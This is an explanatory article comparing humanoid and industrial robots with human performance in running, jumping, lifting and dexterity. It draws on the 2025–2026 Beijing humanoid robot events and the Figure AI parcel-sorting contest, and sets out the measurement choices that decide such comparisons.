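# Robot speed, dexterity and strength compared with human performance

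## What is being compared when a robot is said to match a human?

Robots are programmable machines that move themselves or other things. The International Organization for Standardization defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning, with the same wording in its published robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) and its draft (ISO, 2025). The definition covers factory welding arms, carts that find their own way around a warehouse, and humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions.

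How robots compare with people depends heavily on the task. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026), a report on the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, reports that Chinese humanoids have run faster than the fastest humans, but treats warehouse work and connecting cables as the real test still to come. The claim that a robot "matches a human" therefore means little unless it specifies the ability, the person the robot is compared with and the conditions.

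### How a robot works

Whatever its shape, a robot runs in a loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes the loop roughly as follows. Some sensors measure the robot itself, including the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, while others, such as cameras, distance sensors and touch pads, measure its surroundings. A program called the policy, now usually a trained neural network, uses these readings to choose a movement to attempt. A controller converts the movement into commands for the actuators, which are the motors with their gearing, or the hydraulic cylinders, that move the joints. As the robot moves and changes its surroundings, the sensors measure the result and the cycle repeats.

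Some policies do one thing, such as keeping a two-legged robot upright. Others are broader, such as vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

Any part of the loop can limit what the robot achieves. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. If the gripper closes and misses the cup, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may not have suited the cup, or the movement may have come too late. A stronger motor would fix none of these problems. The robot also needs another sensor reading to detect the miss, because the gripper can close without holding the cup.

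Delay alone can spoil a movement. If a camera image takes 50 milliseconds to affect the motors, a hand travelling at 1 metre per second moves 5 centimetres before the robot can respond to that image. For this reason, engineers often run the control loop at several rates, planning the task slowly and correcting contact much faster.

### Speed, strength, dexterity and agility

Speed is the easiest to define. ISO calls it path velocity, the change of position per unit of time along a path, measured in metres per second for a runner or a robot's hand. In everyday use, "speed" can also mean seconds per finished item, or reaction time, the delay in milliseconds between an event and the start of the response. A robot that is fast by one of these measures may be slow by another. For example, an arm whose hand travels at 2 metres per second may still need 20 seconds to pick up a sock if it spends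 most of that time finding a grip.

Strength is measured as force, in newtons, or at a joint as torque, in newton-metres. Torque is force multiplied by its distance from the joint. Gravity pulls on a 20-kilogram box with about 196 newtons, so holding it half a metre out from the shoulder takes about 98 newton-metres, not counting the weight of the arm. Raising the box by a metre takes about 196 joules of energy at any speed, but doing it in one second instead of four takes four times the power, 196 watts instead of 49. How much a robot can lift therefore depends on how fast it lifts, and also on how often. A single payload figure in a product announcement could be either the rated load, which ISO defines as the most a robot can carry in normal operation with no loss of specified performance, or the limiting load, which is the most it can take without damage under restricted conditions.

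Dexterity has no unit, and ISO's draft has no entry for the word. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, counts a hand as dexterous if it can change an object's pose (its position and orientation) without putting the object down. By that test, a gripper with two parallel jaws has almost no dexterity, though it can hold almost anything. Precision, such as an industrial arm's ability to return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre all day, is a separate property. In the wider sense that matters for most jobs, dexterity is the ability to grasp, turn and use varied objects with controlled force.

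Researchers measure this indirectly, by the share of attempts that succeed, the time each one takes, and the error in millimetres or degrees. These measures are loose. Among the grasping papers that Abuelsamen surveyed, one required the object to stay 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. For turning an object within the hand, OpenAI set a tolerance of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), which would be too imprecise for putting a key in a lock. Later work has kept or tightened that tolerance.

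Agility is the ability to change speed, direction or posture quickly in response to events. ISO has no entry for it either, but its components can be measured, including acceleration (in metres per second squared), stopping distance (in metres) and time to recover from a push (in seconds). Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If two robots are both running at a top speed of 10 metres per second, one that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 2 needs 25. Whether a speed record includes any agility depends on the rules. A race that ends at the finish line requires less agility than one in which the robot must also stop. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller behind the 100-metre record of the two-legged robot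 Cassie, which had to start and finish in a standing position.

### The choices that decide a comparison

The human baseline is the person or group the robot is compared with. It may be a record holder, a trained worker or a typical adult, and these people can differ from one another by more than any of them differs from the robot. In May 2026 Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, set its Figure 03 model against an intern at the company, Aimé Gérard, for ten hours of parcel sorting. Gérard won by 12,924 parcels to 12,734, according to Choi (2026), *Silicon Valley test pits human against robot*; other outlets give the robot's total as 12,732. Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026), a Polish account of the contest, reports that he normally does visual work and went from his desk to the conveyor belt with no training or preparation. Someone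 with years on a sorting line would probably have won by more, but a contest with only one human can't show how much more.

Evaluators of AI models have run into the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the machine's. Organizers of a parcel-sorting contest could report the same details.

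The comparison also depends on the machine's body. A machine built for one task can take whatever shape suits that task, and it can be far stronger or faster than any person, as cranes and cars have long been. A humanoid's shape is constrained by the need to fit the stairs, doors and tools that people use. If a humanoid sorts parcels at a human pace, that is some evidence about what else the same body might do, whereas a dedicated sorting machine working ten times as fast is evidence only about sorting parcels. Size also affects the comparison. In *Draft* (2026), a study of robot body designs, the design nicknamed the cheetah had a slightly lower top speed than the much larger bear, but ranked slightly ahead once the speeds were adjusted for body size. Both rankings are valid, since a delivery firm would want the raw speed and an engineer choosing a leg design might want the adjusted one.

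The comparison also depends on who controlled the robot's movements, which can be hard to tell by watching. In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot in real time, as in bomb disposal and much robotic surgery. In shared autonomy, the person and the robot each make some of the decisions during the task. For example, an operator might steer while the program brakes for obstacles. Nobody chooses or guides an autonomous robot's movements during the task. If a robot folds a shirt under teleoperation, its motors, joints and hands were good enough for the job, but a person supplied the judgement. If the same robot then fails on its own, the fault most likely lies in its sensing or its control policy.

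Video seldom shows whether a robot is working without human help. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some viewers of an earlier Figure AI broadcast doubted it was fully real, while Choi relays the company's statement that the system runs fully autonomously. Even a robot truthfully described as autonomous may have people who tidy up after it fails. Gao and colleagues therefore also consider recovery and continued operation, and treat a robot as less autonomous the more it depends on people for these.

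For both people and machines, peak performance differs from sustained performance. Heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* gives averages for the parcel contest of 2.79 seconds a parcel for Gérard and 2.83 for the robot. These figures match ten hours divided by the number of parcels each sorted, so Gérard's average includes his breaks. If his breaks totalled an hour, he took about 2.5 seconds a parcel while working. By the end, his fingers were blistered and he could barely feel his left arm, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng thi phân loại*.

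"The robot" was actually several robots working in turns. Heise online puts the battery life at about four hours, Soha reports swaps roughly every hour, and Spider's Web describes one robot working while two charge. This is a fair comparison of two workstations, but it favors the robot if read as a comparison of one machine with one person.

Surroundings matter because a policy trained under one set of conditions may fail under another. Gao and colleagues point out that being able to recognise a new cup does not mean a robot can work out how to grip it. They add that the task, the place and the robot's body can all change at once, which makes it hard to work out what needs adapting. Much of that difficulty disappears when a robot does one kind of job at a conveyor belt for ten hours, or works in a laboratory where engineers have chosen the lighting and arranged the objects.

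Finally, a result can be one best attempt or an average that includes failures. Athletics records use the best attempt, but an employer cares about the average. During Figure AI's 200-hour run, heise online noted, a robot dropped a package on the floor and another package did not go onto the belt correctly. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, told reporters after the contest that such errors meant the technology was not ready for deployment, according to Soha. Choi's report gives parcel totals for both sides but no error counts.

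Research papers also often give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success, according to *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing policies on physical robots. Only 70 of Abuelsamen's 113 papers state the number of trials behind a success rate, and no two of the 98 that state a success criterion use the same one. A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of reliability. A robot that succeeds 83% of the time will complete twenty attempts in a row about once in forty tries (0.83 to the twentieth power is 0.024), so a perfect score out of twenty does not rule out a robot that fails one time in six. Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting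 the real one.

### One robot, one worker and a pallet of boxes

A hypothetical case shows how much these choices can affect the comparison. A humanoid robot moves boxes from a pallet to a shelf, taking 6 seconds a box when nothing goes wrong. It drops or misplaces one box in 25, and each time it stands idle for two minutes until somebody clears up. A trained worker takes 8 seconds a box, rarely drops one, and works seven hours of an eight-hour shift. An office worker filling in for the day takes 12 seconds a box.

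Throughput is the number of tasks completed correctly per hour, with failures and recovery time included. In 25 attempts, the robot spent 150 seconds moving and 120 seconds waiting, and put 24 boxes on the shelf. That is 11.25 seconds a box, or 320 boxes an hour, a little over half its clean-run rate. If the boxes vary in size and weight, the robot fumbles one in ten and its throughput falls to 180 an hour, while the trained worker slows to 9 seconds a box, or 400 an hour. With the original boxes and a remote operator who clears each failure in 20 seconds, the robot's throughput rises to about 510 an hour. Over a whole day, the robot spends one hour charging for every four hours it works.

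| What someone measures | Robot | Human | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run against the trained worker | 600 an hour | 450 an hour | Faster than a human |
| Failures counted, trained worker | 320 an hour | 450 an hour | Slower than a human |
| Failures counted, office worker | 320 an hour | 300 an hour | Faster than a human |
| Unfamiliar boxes, trained worker | 180 an hour | 400 an hour | Slower than a human |
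| Remote operator clears failures, trained worker | about 510 an hour | 450 an hour | Faster than a human |
| Whole day against one worker's shift | about 6,100 a day | 3,150 a day | Faster than a human |
| Whole day against three workers in shifts | about 6,100 a day | 9,450 a day | Slower than a human |

All seven headlines are accurate. The last row is most relevant to a warehouse manager who already staffs the pallet round the clock. The row with the remote operator does not include the operator's wages, and the clean run mainly interests robot designers.

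### A checklist for any claim

- Which ability is the claim about, and in what unit?
- Who was the human? How many people were there, how skilled, with how much practice and what breaks?
- Was the machine a humanoid, an arm or something special-purpose, and how big was it?
- Did anyone guide the movements, and how often did someone step in?
- How long did the performance last, and how many machines took turns?
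- Were the place and the objects new to the robot?
- How many attempts were there, what counted as success, and does the figure include the failures?
- Who ran the test, and did they have something to sell?

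## How fast do humanoid robots run and jump?

The fastest humanoids now beat the best human times over 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and the half-marathon. Nearly all the improvement came within about a year, at two annual events in Beijing. The E-Town half-marathon first put robots and people on the same route in April 2025, and the World Humanoid Robot Games began that August. At the second Games, in August 2026, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to an indoor speed-skating oval for 51 events, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

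The 2026 track times below come from Live Science and AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The robots' half-marathon times come from AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The 2025 100-metre time comes from Yang's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), and the 2025 400-metre time comes from The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026). The average speeds are distance divided by time.

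| Race | Date | Robot | Time | Average speed | Conditions | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | 21.50 s | 4.7 m/s | Games with much remote control | 9.58 s (10.4 m/s), Usain Bolt, 2009 |
| 100 m heat | 22 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 9.39 s | 10.6 m/s | Autonomous, indoors | same |
| 100 m semifinal | 25 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 8.86 s | 11.3 m/s | Autonomous, indoors | same |
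| 100 m final | 26 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | Autonomous, indoors | same |
| 400 m | August 2025 | Unitree H1 | 88 s | 4.5 m/s | Games with much remote control | 43.03 s (9.3 m/s), Wayde van Niekerk, 2016 |
| 400 m | 23 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | Autonomous, indoors | same |
| 1,500 m | 23 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 2:21.63 | 10.6 m/s | Autonomous, indoors | 3:26.00 (7.3 m/s), Hicham El Guerrouj, 1998 |
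| Half-marathon | April 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s | Road, battery changes allowed | 57:20 (6.1 m/s), Jacob Kiplimo, 2026 |
| Half-marathon | 19 April 2026 | Honor Lightning | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s | Road, autonomous | same |
| Half-marathon | 19 April 2026 | Honor Lightning | 48:19 | 7.3 m/s | Road, remote-controlled | same |

Reports disagree about two of the sprint times. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best 100 metres of the 2025 Games as just over 12 seconds, but Yang gives 21.50, as does the city's own account, Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026). The other disputed time is 9.32 seconds. Beijing Youth Daily's (北京青年报) *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) credits Tiangong Ultra with that time two hours after the 9.39, but Ibrahim and Chan's *Humanoid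 Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (2026) reports it as the phone maker Honor's own figure for a trial before the opening. AP's list of the Games records leaves it out, and so does the table.

The two-legged robot Cassie set a 100-metre record of 24.73 seconds in 2022. The record for two-legged robots fell by about three seconds in the three years to August 2025, and by almost thirteen seconds in the year after that.

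The Tiangong Ultra that ran 8.64 seconds differs in much of its design from the earlier robot of the same name. Its maker, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid), lists more powerful joint motors, a new body layout, lower air resistance and cooling suited to each event, according to 吳 in *機械人再破人類記錄 原地跳高2.88米為去年冠軍成績3倍｜有片*. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the builders had also removed joints from the shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles and left out wrists and hands. The robot is therefore more specialised than most people would expect of a "humanoid". Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, attributes the gains to engineering and investment rather than a breakthrough, The Next Web reports.

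### The longer the race, the more fatigue matters

The robots beat the human record by the widest margin over 1,500 metres, where they took about 31% less time. They took about 10% less time over 100 metres, 11% less over 400 metres and 12% less over the half-marathon.

Robots compare better with humans at 1,500 metres mostly because humans tire. El Guerrouj's average speed was 30% below Bolt's, while Tiangong Ultra was only 8% slower over 1,500 metres than in its best sprint. Its average speed was slightly higher over 1,500 metres than over 400, probably because a slow start takes up a bigger share of a short race. The next two finishers in the 1,500 metres, at 2:30.00 and 2:30.22, also beat the human record comfortably, so the result did not depend on one exceptional machine. 吳 reports in *天工機械人運動會亮眼* that all four robots in the 400-metre final finished between 38.15 and 40.08 seconds,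 and that three of them were Honor's.

The robots' lead shrinks again over the half-marathon. Heat in the motors, battery charge, or the slopes and turns of a road course could explain this. So could the change of robot, since Honor's Lightning is a different machine and ran four months before the Games. We can't tell from the results which of these is responsible. Lightning's remote-controlled run still averaged 7.3 metres per second over 21 kilometres, the same speed El Guerrouj averaged over 1,500 metres.

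### Step length and step rate

A runner's speed is step length multiplied by step rate. Bolt took 41 steps in his 100-metre record run, averaging 2.44 metres per step. He reacted to the gun in 0.146 seconds, then ran for 9.43 seconds at 4.35 steps per second. His average speed while running was therefore 10.6 metres per second.

Tiangong Ultra took shorter, more frequent steps than Bolt. According to the Reuters video review in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), it stood still for almost a full second of its 9.39-second heat, then took more than 50 steps. If it waited exactly one second and took exactly 50 steps in the remaining 8.39 seconds, its steps would have averaged 2.00 metres, 18% shorter than Bolt's, at about 5.96 per second, 37% more than Bolt. Its average speed while moving would have been 11.9 metres per second. If it took 55 steps,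 they would have averaged 1.82 metres, at about 6.6 per second.

Electric motors suit this gait. Muscles can only pull, so opposing muscle groups take turns swinging a human leg forward and back, and each group needs time to build up and release force. A motor produces rotation directly at the joint, Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at the South Korean university KAIST, told Reuters. The controller can reverse the push simply by reversing the current. Park Suhan of Kwangwoon University thinks Tiangong Ultra's gait reflects what its motors do best rather than an effort to copy human sprinters.

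Short steps also help with balance. At about six steps a second, the robot puts a foot down every 0.17 seconds, compared with every 0.23 seconds for Bolt, so it has more chances to correct a lean before it falls. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told Reuters that she expects wide strides would make the robots fall.

Leg design also affects speed, because the effort of swinging a mass rises with the square of its distance from the hip. A kilogram at the ankle, 0.9 metres below the hip, is nine times as hard to swing as a kilogram 0.3 metres below it. Walter says the builders moved mass up the limbs for this reason. Honor also worked on step length, lengthening its robot's legs by 10 centimetres to 1.05 metres before the Games, according to The Next Web. If the angle and rate of each stride stayed the same, that would make the robot about a tenth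 faster, though a longer leg is also harder to swing.

Tiangong Ultra held its top speed to the finish line in its 9.39-second 100-metre run. Its motors were heating up and its battery was draining, but not enough to slow it noticeably. Matt Bundle, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Montana, told Reuters that even world-class sprinters slow in the last 20 metres as fatigue affects their nerves and muscles.

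### The slow start

Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University, estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before Tiangong Ultra. If he is right, the robot made up about two seconds over the remaining 95 metres.

Part of the delay came after the starting signal, which the robot apparently failed to register. The rest comes from how it stands. A runner who accelerates hard has to lean forward, or the push from the feet will tip the body backward. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared takes a lean of about 27 degrees. Human sprinters achieve this lean by crouching in starting blocks, which also give them something to push against. Tiangong Ultra starts upright without blocks, and its heavy legs limit its early acceleration, according to NDTV's *After Outrunning Usain Bolt, China's Robot Champion Races Towards Real-World Work*, a Reuters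 interview with Jack Guo, who leads the robot's development. Past about 10 metres per second, the robot keeps gaining speed.

Much of the robot's improvement during the Games seems to have come from reacting faster to the starting signal. Guo estimates that his team cut roughly half a second from the starting response by the semifinal, which could explain nearly all of the 0.53-second improvement between the heat and the semifinal. However, the robot also used a different running program in each round. The last 0.22 seconds of improvement came from an even faster reaction and from late acceleration.

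### The padded wall

The sprint looks least like a human one at the finish. AP reports that several robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the line. Sparks flew from some of them, staff used fire extinguishers on those lying on the ground, and almost all the robots left on stretchers.

Tiangong Ultra weighs 75 kilograms and can run faster than 17 metres per second, according to NDTV. Stopping from that speed takes 29 metres if the robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking twice as hard, which is close to the limit of grip for most shoes on most floors, still takes more than 14 metres. The robots crashed partly because the organizers had put the mat just beyond a short run-off area. But hard braking is also difficult for a two-legged machine, which has to lean back and plant its feet ahead of its body without tipping over. Guo calls braking a major challenge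 and says later versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture.

A 75-kilogram robot running at 17 metres per second has about 10,800 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain by falling nearly 15 metres. It would be too dangerous to run at that speed near people. The Next Web reports that Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, had already dismissed an earlier Beijing robot race as showing "no safety at all". Cassie had to finish its 100 metres standing, but it averaged only 4 metres per second. At the same braking rate, a robot running at 17 metres per second would need about 18 times the distance to stop.

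Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 and 1,500 metres, so the model can run bends. X-Humanoid says it trained the robot for those races with cornering speed and pacing in mind. Walter's stronger claim, that the sprinters could not run the bend to slow down, may still be true of the 100-metre programs at full speed.

### What the rules allowed

In the first half-marathon, teams could change batteries and bring in a substitute robot for a time penalty, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, and the winner followed a human pacer over a course with slopes and turns. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators guided most of the robots throughout the race. Even with this help, only six of the 21 robots finished. Others stumbled, ran out of control or lay down at the start, according to The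 Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

For 2026 the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. With that penalty, a remote-controlled robot's 48:19 becomes about 57:59, well behind the 50:26 run by an autonomous robot and slightly slower than Kiplimo's record. People and robots covered the same route in separate lanes, so no robot had to pass a human runner. About 40% of the entries were autonomous, but their teams had given them the route in advance, so they had to stay upright and on course but did not have to find the way.

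Both Honor robots were Lightnings, so comparing their times shows roughly how much autonomy slowed the robot down. The autonomous robot took 4% longer, including the time it lost when it hit a barricade near the end, fell, and had to be helped up by people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Two runs are limited evidence, but a robot steering itself on a prepared road seems to lose little time. The fall matters more for judging the result, because it means the robot did not cover the course entirely on its own.

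In 2026, 112 teams entered, and only about 40% of them ran autonomously. The Next Web therefore overstates the year's progress when it describes a move from six finishers to more than 100 teams with autonomous navigation, and it compares finishers with entrants. Falls were less common than in 2025, but a fair comparison would need the number of finishers in 2026.

At the 2026 Games, all the track races except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle events had to be fully autonomous, X-Humanoid's deputy general manager told the Beijing Youth Daily. On a straight indoor track, autonomy mostly means keeping balance and staying in lane. Guo's team had trained three running programs in simulation, and engineers chose one for each round, but no operator directed the steps. In the 400 metres for robots no taller than 1.4 metres, the winning time was 45.66 seconds, but another robot had run 44.80 before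 a 30-second penalty dropped it to third, according to 刘 (2026), in *机器人“害羞式跑姿”冲刺夺冠*.

### How often they failed

At the 2026 Games, one of Honor's robots lost a leg mid-sprint, and many others tripped or stumbled, according to Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* (2026). Guo's team brought out backup machines while crews repaired damaged ones, and a new program that had worked repeatedly in trials on the morning of the final failed on the competition track. Guo also described differences between individual robots as a problem. The three sprint records may therefore have been set by more than one machine of the same model. Team Tianzhuo ran the 9.39 and Team Tianjiao the 8.64, both with Tiangong Ultras.

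Robots were much slower in the 4×100-metre relay, where they had to coordinate. The organizers dispensed with the baton and counted a handover as complete when the two robots' bodies overlapped within a 30-metre zone. The Tiangong team, one of the few to finish, won in 2:20.79, the Beijing Youth Daily reports. Four runs at the pace of the 9.39-second heat would take under 38 seconds. The human record, with a baton, is 36.84 seconds.

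Rough ground also slows the robots. Tiangong Omni, X-Humanoid's smaller model, won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4:11.44, over crossed slopes, a seesaw, swinging tyres, stepping posts, a low net and a high platform. An Omni had covered 400 metres on the flat in 45.66 seconds, between five and six times as fast. People also slow down over such a course, so the ratio doesn't measure how far robots lag behind them, but it does show that a flat-track time is a poor guide to how fast a robot would move on a building site.

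### The high jump and the long jump

At the opening ceremony on 22 August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra jumped 2.8843 metres from a standstill. Many reports compared this with Javier Sotomayor's 1993 human record of 2.45 metres, which was set in a different event. Sotomayor took a run-up, jumped off one foot and went over the bar backwards, a technique that turns forward speed into height. 世界新聞網's *人形機器人運動會╱Ultra立定跳高2.88米 打破人類紀錄* wrongly calls 2.45 metres the human standing record.

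The best human standing jumps are much lower. *视频｜远超人类，机器人跳高跳出2.8843米* (王, 2026) gives a record of about 1.6 metres, which is close to the Olympic marks of the early 1900s, when the standing high jump was still in the Games. The Swedish athlete Rune Almén is usually credited with 1.90 metres in 1980. The robot's lead over either figure is larger than the headline comparison with Sotomayor implies.

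It is less clear how the officials measured the height. Live Science and Yang both write that the robot "cleared" 2.88 metres, which suggests a bar, but nobody sets a bar to a tenth of a millimetre. The figure looks more like a reading from an instrument that tracked some part of the body. That part probably wasn't the head, because the winning height in 2025 was 95.641 centimetres, lower than the head of a full-size humanoid standing still. The robot's takeoff speed depends on what was measured. If its centre of mass began a metre above the floor and just passed over a bar at 2.88 metres, it left the ground at about 6.1 metres per second. If its body rose by the full 2.88 metres, it left at 7.5 metres per second, which takes about 50% more energy. If the officials measured the feet, the robot could add height by tucking up its legs.

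王 also notes that the 2.8843-metre jump was in a demonstration. Another X-Humanoid robot won the competition three days later with 3.40 metres, which CRI's *로봇 제자리 높이뛰기 최고성적 3.4미터 달성* (2026) confirms. X-Humanoid says it trained its jumper with data from human athletes, combining imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It also used measurements from real jumps to correct the simulation, so that a jump learned there would work on the physical robot.

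People still hold the long-jump record. A robot from Team Tianjiao won the long jump at the World Humanoid Robot Games with 7.97 metres, after jumps of 7.32 and 7.62, according to LaPresse's *World Humanoid Robot Games, l'oro nel salto in lungo con un balzo* (2026). Mike Powell's human record, set in 1991, is 8.95 metres. Only six of the 21 teams managed a valid attempt. Tiangong Ultra robots took the first four places, and that model can sprint faster than any human long jumper, so the robots probably lose distance at the take-off, where they must hit the board at speed and turn some of that speed upward from one leg.

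The improvement in the long jump is also smaller than it looks. The city government compares jumps of more than 7 metres with a best of 1.25 metres in 2025, but the 1.25 metres was most likely a standing jump, because the Beijing Youth Daily lists the long jump as new in 2026 and mentions a separate standing long jump.

### Speed claims outside competition

Several makers have announced top speeds without a race. In February 2026, Zhejiang University and the Shanghai company JingShi Technology, also known as MirrorMe, said their humanoid Bolt had reached 10 metres per second, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). With that top speed, a robot would need more than 10 seconds to run 100 metres from a standing start. On 17 August Unitree, a large Chinese maker of humanoids, claimed that a new model could run at 12.66 metres per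 second, slightly above Usain Bolt's peak of about 12.4, and make a standing jump of about 2 metres. Honor claimed a peak of 14.5 metres per second for its 9.32-second trial.

Published speeds are hard to compare with race results. 世界新聞網 reports that a Unitree team finished last in its 100-metre heat in 12.41 seconds and that its robot fell after the line. Unitree, however, said that customers or partners had modified some of the Unitree robots at the Games and that those robots' results were not its own. Published speeds can also be too low. The Next Web's half-marathon report gives Honor's figure of 4 metres per second for Lightning, but at that speed the race would have taken 88 minutes.

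### Since August 2026

The August results seem to have stood into the autumn. In early November, an exhibitor at an import fair in Shanghai was still citing 8.64 seconds and 3.4 metres for the robots on show, according to Mondo's *Kineski robot brži od Juseina Bolta*.

On 8 November a much smaller humanoid, the 80-centimetre Qestr, started an ultramarathon in Antarctica at about −24 °C, according to Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026). It wore a thermal jacket, but its battery failed after about 3 kilometres. The human winner covered 100 miles in just over 17 hours. Qestr isn't comparable with Lightning or Tiangong Ultra, and nobody has reported how those two would perform in such cold.

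## How strong are robots, and what limits them?

At the same Games where a humanoid outran Usain Bolt, the winning robot in weightlifting lifted 16 kilograms, according to TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026). Alireza Yousefi of Iran set the human clean and jerk record for the heaviest class, 261 kilograms, in May 2026, according to Men's Fitness' *Who is the strongest man in the world?* (2026). The strongest factory arms lift almost nine times that. Much of the difference between the humanoid and the factory arms comes from the humanoid having to hold itself up and carry its own motors and battery.

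### Fixed arms, hydraulic machines and humanoids

The floor supports a fixed arm's weight, and the mains supply its power. The strongest arm in FANUC's *M-2000 Series*, a Japanese line of electric industrial robots, weighs 11,000 kilograms and is rated to lift 2,300, enough to pick up a car. However, the joints that do most of the lifting turn slowly, at 14 degrees per second. In a version rated for 1,200 kilograms, about half the load, the same joints turn at 30 degrees per second, about twice the speed.

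In a hydraulic machine, a pump puts oil under pressure and a valve lets it into a cylinder, where it pushes a piston with a force equal to the pressure times the piston's area. At 21 megapascals, an ordinary pressure for industrial machinery, a piston 2.5 centimetres across pushes with about 10,300 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne. The cylinder can be light because the pump, oil tank and engine are elsewhere, so a strength-to-weight figure for the cylinder alone leaves out most of the machine.

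The largest recent humanoid example is Neo1, a four-metre hydraulic robot from the Beijing company NeodraDynamics. The company says it weighs 1.2 tonnes and moves 500 kilograms with both arms, according to Exame's *China cria robô gigante de 4 metros capaz de levantar meia tonelada* (2026). No independent laboratory has checked the figures, and OKDIARIO's *China está enseñando en Shanghái un robot hidráulico* (2026) notes that the company's statements about the robot's precision differ by a factor of ten. Neo1 takes its power through a cable, an operator controls it remotely, and its walking is still in development. The company plans to mount the arms on a wheeled base instead, which would make it more like a small crane than a humanoid. The American company Boston Dynamics, by contrast, replaced its hydraulic humanoid, Atlas, with an electric one in 2024.

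The electric Atlas weighs 90 kilograms. Its specification sheet from Boston Dynamics (2026) lists its weight capacity as 50 kilograms "instant", 30 sustained and 20 with one hand. The RayNex G3, from the Hong Kong company NineRay, weighs less than 60 kilograms and lifted a 50-kilogram bar in a demonstration, according to Xataka's *Hong Kong presenta un robot humanoide capaz de cargar 50 kilos*. NineRay claims a routine load of 30 kilograms and a deadlift of 100 to 200, a range too wide to be very informative. UA.News' *A humanoid robot capable of coordinating its entire body during physical exertion* reports that a research humanoid from KAIST in South Korea lifts 20 kilograms and pushes 35-kilogram objects, though its developers are still working out its limits.

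| Lifter | Own mass | Load | Load ÷ own mass | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC M-2000iA/2300, fixed arm | 11,000 kg | 2,300 kg | 0.21 | Maker's rating |
| Neo1, hydraulic | 1,200 kg | 500 kg | 0.42 | Maker's claim, unverified |
| Atlas, sustained | 90 kg | 30 kg | 0.33 | Maker's rating |
| Atlas, instant | 90 kg | 50 kg | 0.56 | Maker's rating |
| RayNex G3, routine load | under 60 kg | 30 kg | over 0.5 | Maker's claim |
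| KAIST Humanoid v0.9 | 75 kg | 20 kg | 0.27 | Research demonstration |
| Raúl Flores, deadlift | 165 kg | 511 kg | 3.1 | World record, September 2026 |

The fixed arm lifts the most despite having the lowest ratio in the table, because the ratio only matters for a machine that has to hold itself up. Among the people and machines that do, Flores has by far the highest ratio (body mass from Men's Fitness, 2026). He lifted the 511 kilograms once, no higher than his thighs, wearing a deadlift suit and straps, so it is not a load that anyone could carry around a warehouse.

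### What a worker should lift

Safety limits for workers are far lower than the records. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) defines its recommended weight limit as a load that nearly all healthy workers could lift for up to eight hours without an increased risk of back pain. According to *Assessment of Manual Lifting*, the limit starts at 23 kilograms for an ideal lift and falls as the lift gets more awkward.

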